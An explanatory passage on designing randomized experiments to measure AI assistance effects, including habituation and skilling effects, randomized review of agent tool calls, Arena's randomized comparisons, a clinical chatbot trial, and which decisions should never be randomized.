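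Suppose advice makes support staff 10 percentage points more likely to choose correctly the first time they see it. They gradually stop thinking for themselves, so the benefit falls linearly with the share of their past decisions on which they had advice, to 2 points for people who always had it. If a trial assigns advice by coin toss for every decision, everyone gets advice about half the time and the measured benefit is 6 points, three times what the company would get from providing advice on every decision.

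Wang and Baiocchi separate four effects at a given point in time.

| Effect | Comparison | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Advice on every decision so far, versus none | +2 |
| Immediate | Advice for the first time now, versus none | +10 |
| Habituation | Advice on every decision so far, versus for the first time now | −8 |
| Skilling | Advice until now and then none, versus never any | 0 |

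The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A positive immediate effect followed by a negative habituation effect suggests that staff need retraining, or should get advice only on selected decisions. A negative skilling effect would mean that people have become worse at working alone.

To estimate all four, Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge* design. It randomly assigns some people to receive advice throughout and others to receive none. The rest either start or stop receiving advice at a randomly chosen time. With five time points, there are ten schedules. Comparing people who have just lost the advice with people who never had it gives an estimate of the skilling effect. Splitting people over many schedules makes the estimates noisier, so a company that needs only the global effect is better off comparing "always" with "never". The framework covers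 tools that recommend a single decision and stay fixed during the trial. This excludes most chatbots, though Wang and Baiocchi expect the same concerns to apply to them.

Recent experiments suggest that AI help can affect people's own skills. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomized experiments with 1,222 people on mathematics and reading. After 10 to 15 minutes of AI help, participants persisted less and did worse on their own. The evidence in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) is weaker. People solving logic puzzles improved by 1.95 on the study's reward measure without AI, by 1.66 when AI help was expensive and by 1.32 when it was cheap. The difference between no AI and cheap AI reached only p < 0.10 in a one-sided test.

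A simple carryover design varies the early exposure, then measures everyone under the same conditions. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), the AI either always gave advice or sometimes withheld it during six tasks, and two later tasks measured how readily people accepted its advice. The instructions also told participants whether the AI would sometimes abstain, so the experiment measures the combined effect of being told about abstention and experiencing it.

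Randomizing repeatedly can still work when the outcome is immediate. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) studied 25 psychotherapy students over five weeks. After each practice conversation with a simulated patient, the software chose one of four review exercises with equal probability. The exercise combining AI feedback with reflection on individual remarks scored 1.29 points higher (0.29 to 2.29) on a seven-point usefulness scale than reflecting on the whole session without feedback. But in the next conversation, students who had done this exercise scored lower on asking strong questions, one of four skills that an automated classifier measured.

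Two details weaken the usefulness result. Students rated only 91 of 171 sessions, and the exercise they got may have affected whether they gave a rating. A software fault hid the prompt in some sessions randomly assigned to whole-session reflection. The main analysis treated those students as unavailable, but availability should depend only on what happened before the random assignment. Louie and colleagues also ran an analysis that includes those sessions.

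### A little randomness in deployment

Companies can also randomize a small share of decisions in a live product. Suppose the support desk's agent diagnoses every ticket and then escalates only the problems that persist. On 10% of tickets, the software replaces the agent's decision about whether to escalate with a coin flip, so 5% of tickets get the action the agent didn't choose.

Out of 10,000 tickets, 150 persisting problems would not be escalated and 350 fixed ones would go to a specialist unnecessarily. At the satisfaction rates in the original log, about 45 fewer customers would be satisfied, and specialists would waste time on the fixed problems. But the desk could estimate the effect of escalation to within about 0.08 for persisting problems and 0.03 for fixed ones, without worrying about hidden confounding. It could also use the same log to evaluate any new escalation rule based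 on recorded history, as long as the software stores each draw and its probabilities.

For longer runs, the best review probability depends on what the company wants to measure. Imagine 10,000 runs with 20 tool calls each, where the company normally reviews none of the calls. If it reviews each call with probability 0.05, about 3,600 runs will have no reviews, and for any given call, about 190 runs will have a review only there. The company can then estimate the effect of adding a single review to current practice, without needing a blip model. If it used a fair coin to decide each review, it would be very unlikely to get even one run without reviews. The fair coin is better for measuring a review's effect while later reviews stay random.

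Arena has run a small experiment of this kind since March 2026, turning 10% of direct chats into comparisons between two randomly drawn models. It found that users favored the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if its maker had also built the model used earlier in the chat. Arena corrected for both biases before counting these votes in its rankings from May.

In sensitive areas, companies can ask for consent before randomizing. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots in Google's health app with approval from an ethics board. The study excluded pregnant people and people with known mental health disorders or sexually transmitted infections. Of 5,960 people who consented and were randomized, 1,656 started a conversation and 802 entered the analysis. With the structured chatbots,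 73.8% of people reported feeling prepared for their doctor's visit, compared with 57.0% with a basic one.

Although participants consented, the study still had the usual problems after randomization. The analysis kept 50% of those who started with a structured chatbot but only 42% of those who started with the basic one, mostly because it dropped empty and non-health conversations. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and the structured chatbots may have led more people to discuss health. If so, the remaining groups are not fully comparable. Tan and colleagues repeated their comparison using only each person's first eligible session, which addresses repeated use but not these exclusions.

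Some decisions should never be randomized. A company shouldn't randomly skip the review of an agent's command to delete customer data, or randomly decide whether someone who reports an emergency reaches a human. Even a 1% chance of choosing the riskier option is too high if the harm is severe and irreversible and the safer option is already known. It would also be wrong to randomize who gets something they are entitled to, such as a refund required by law.

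The company can still randomize among options it would be willing to give any customer. For example, it could review every deletion and randomize review only for calls it can easily undo. It could also add reviews at random where there are none now, without removing any existing safeguard. The resulting log can't show what would happen if nobody reviewed deletions, so the company can study that question only in a simulator.
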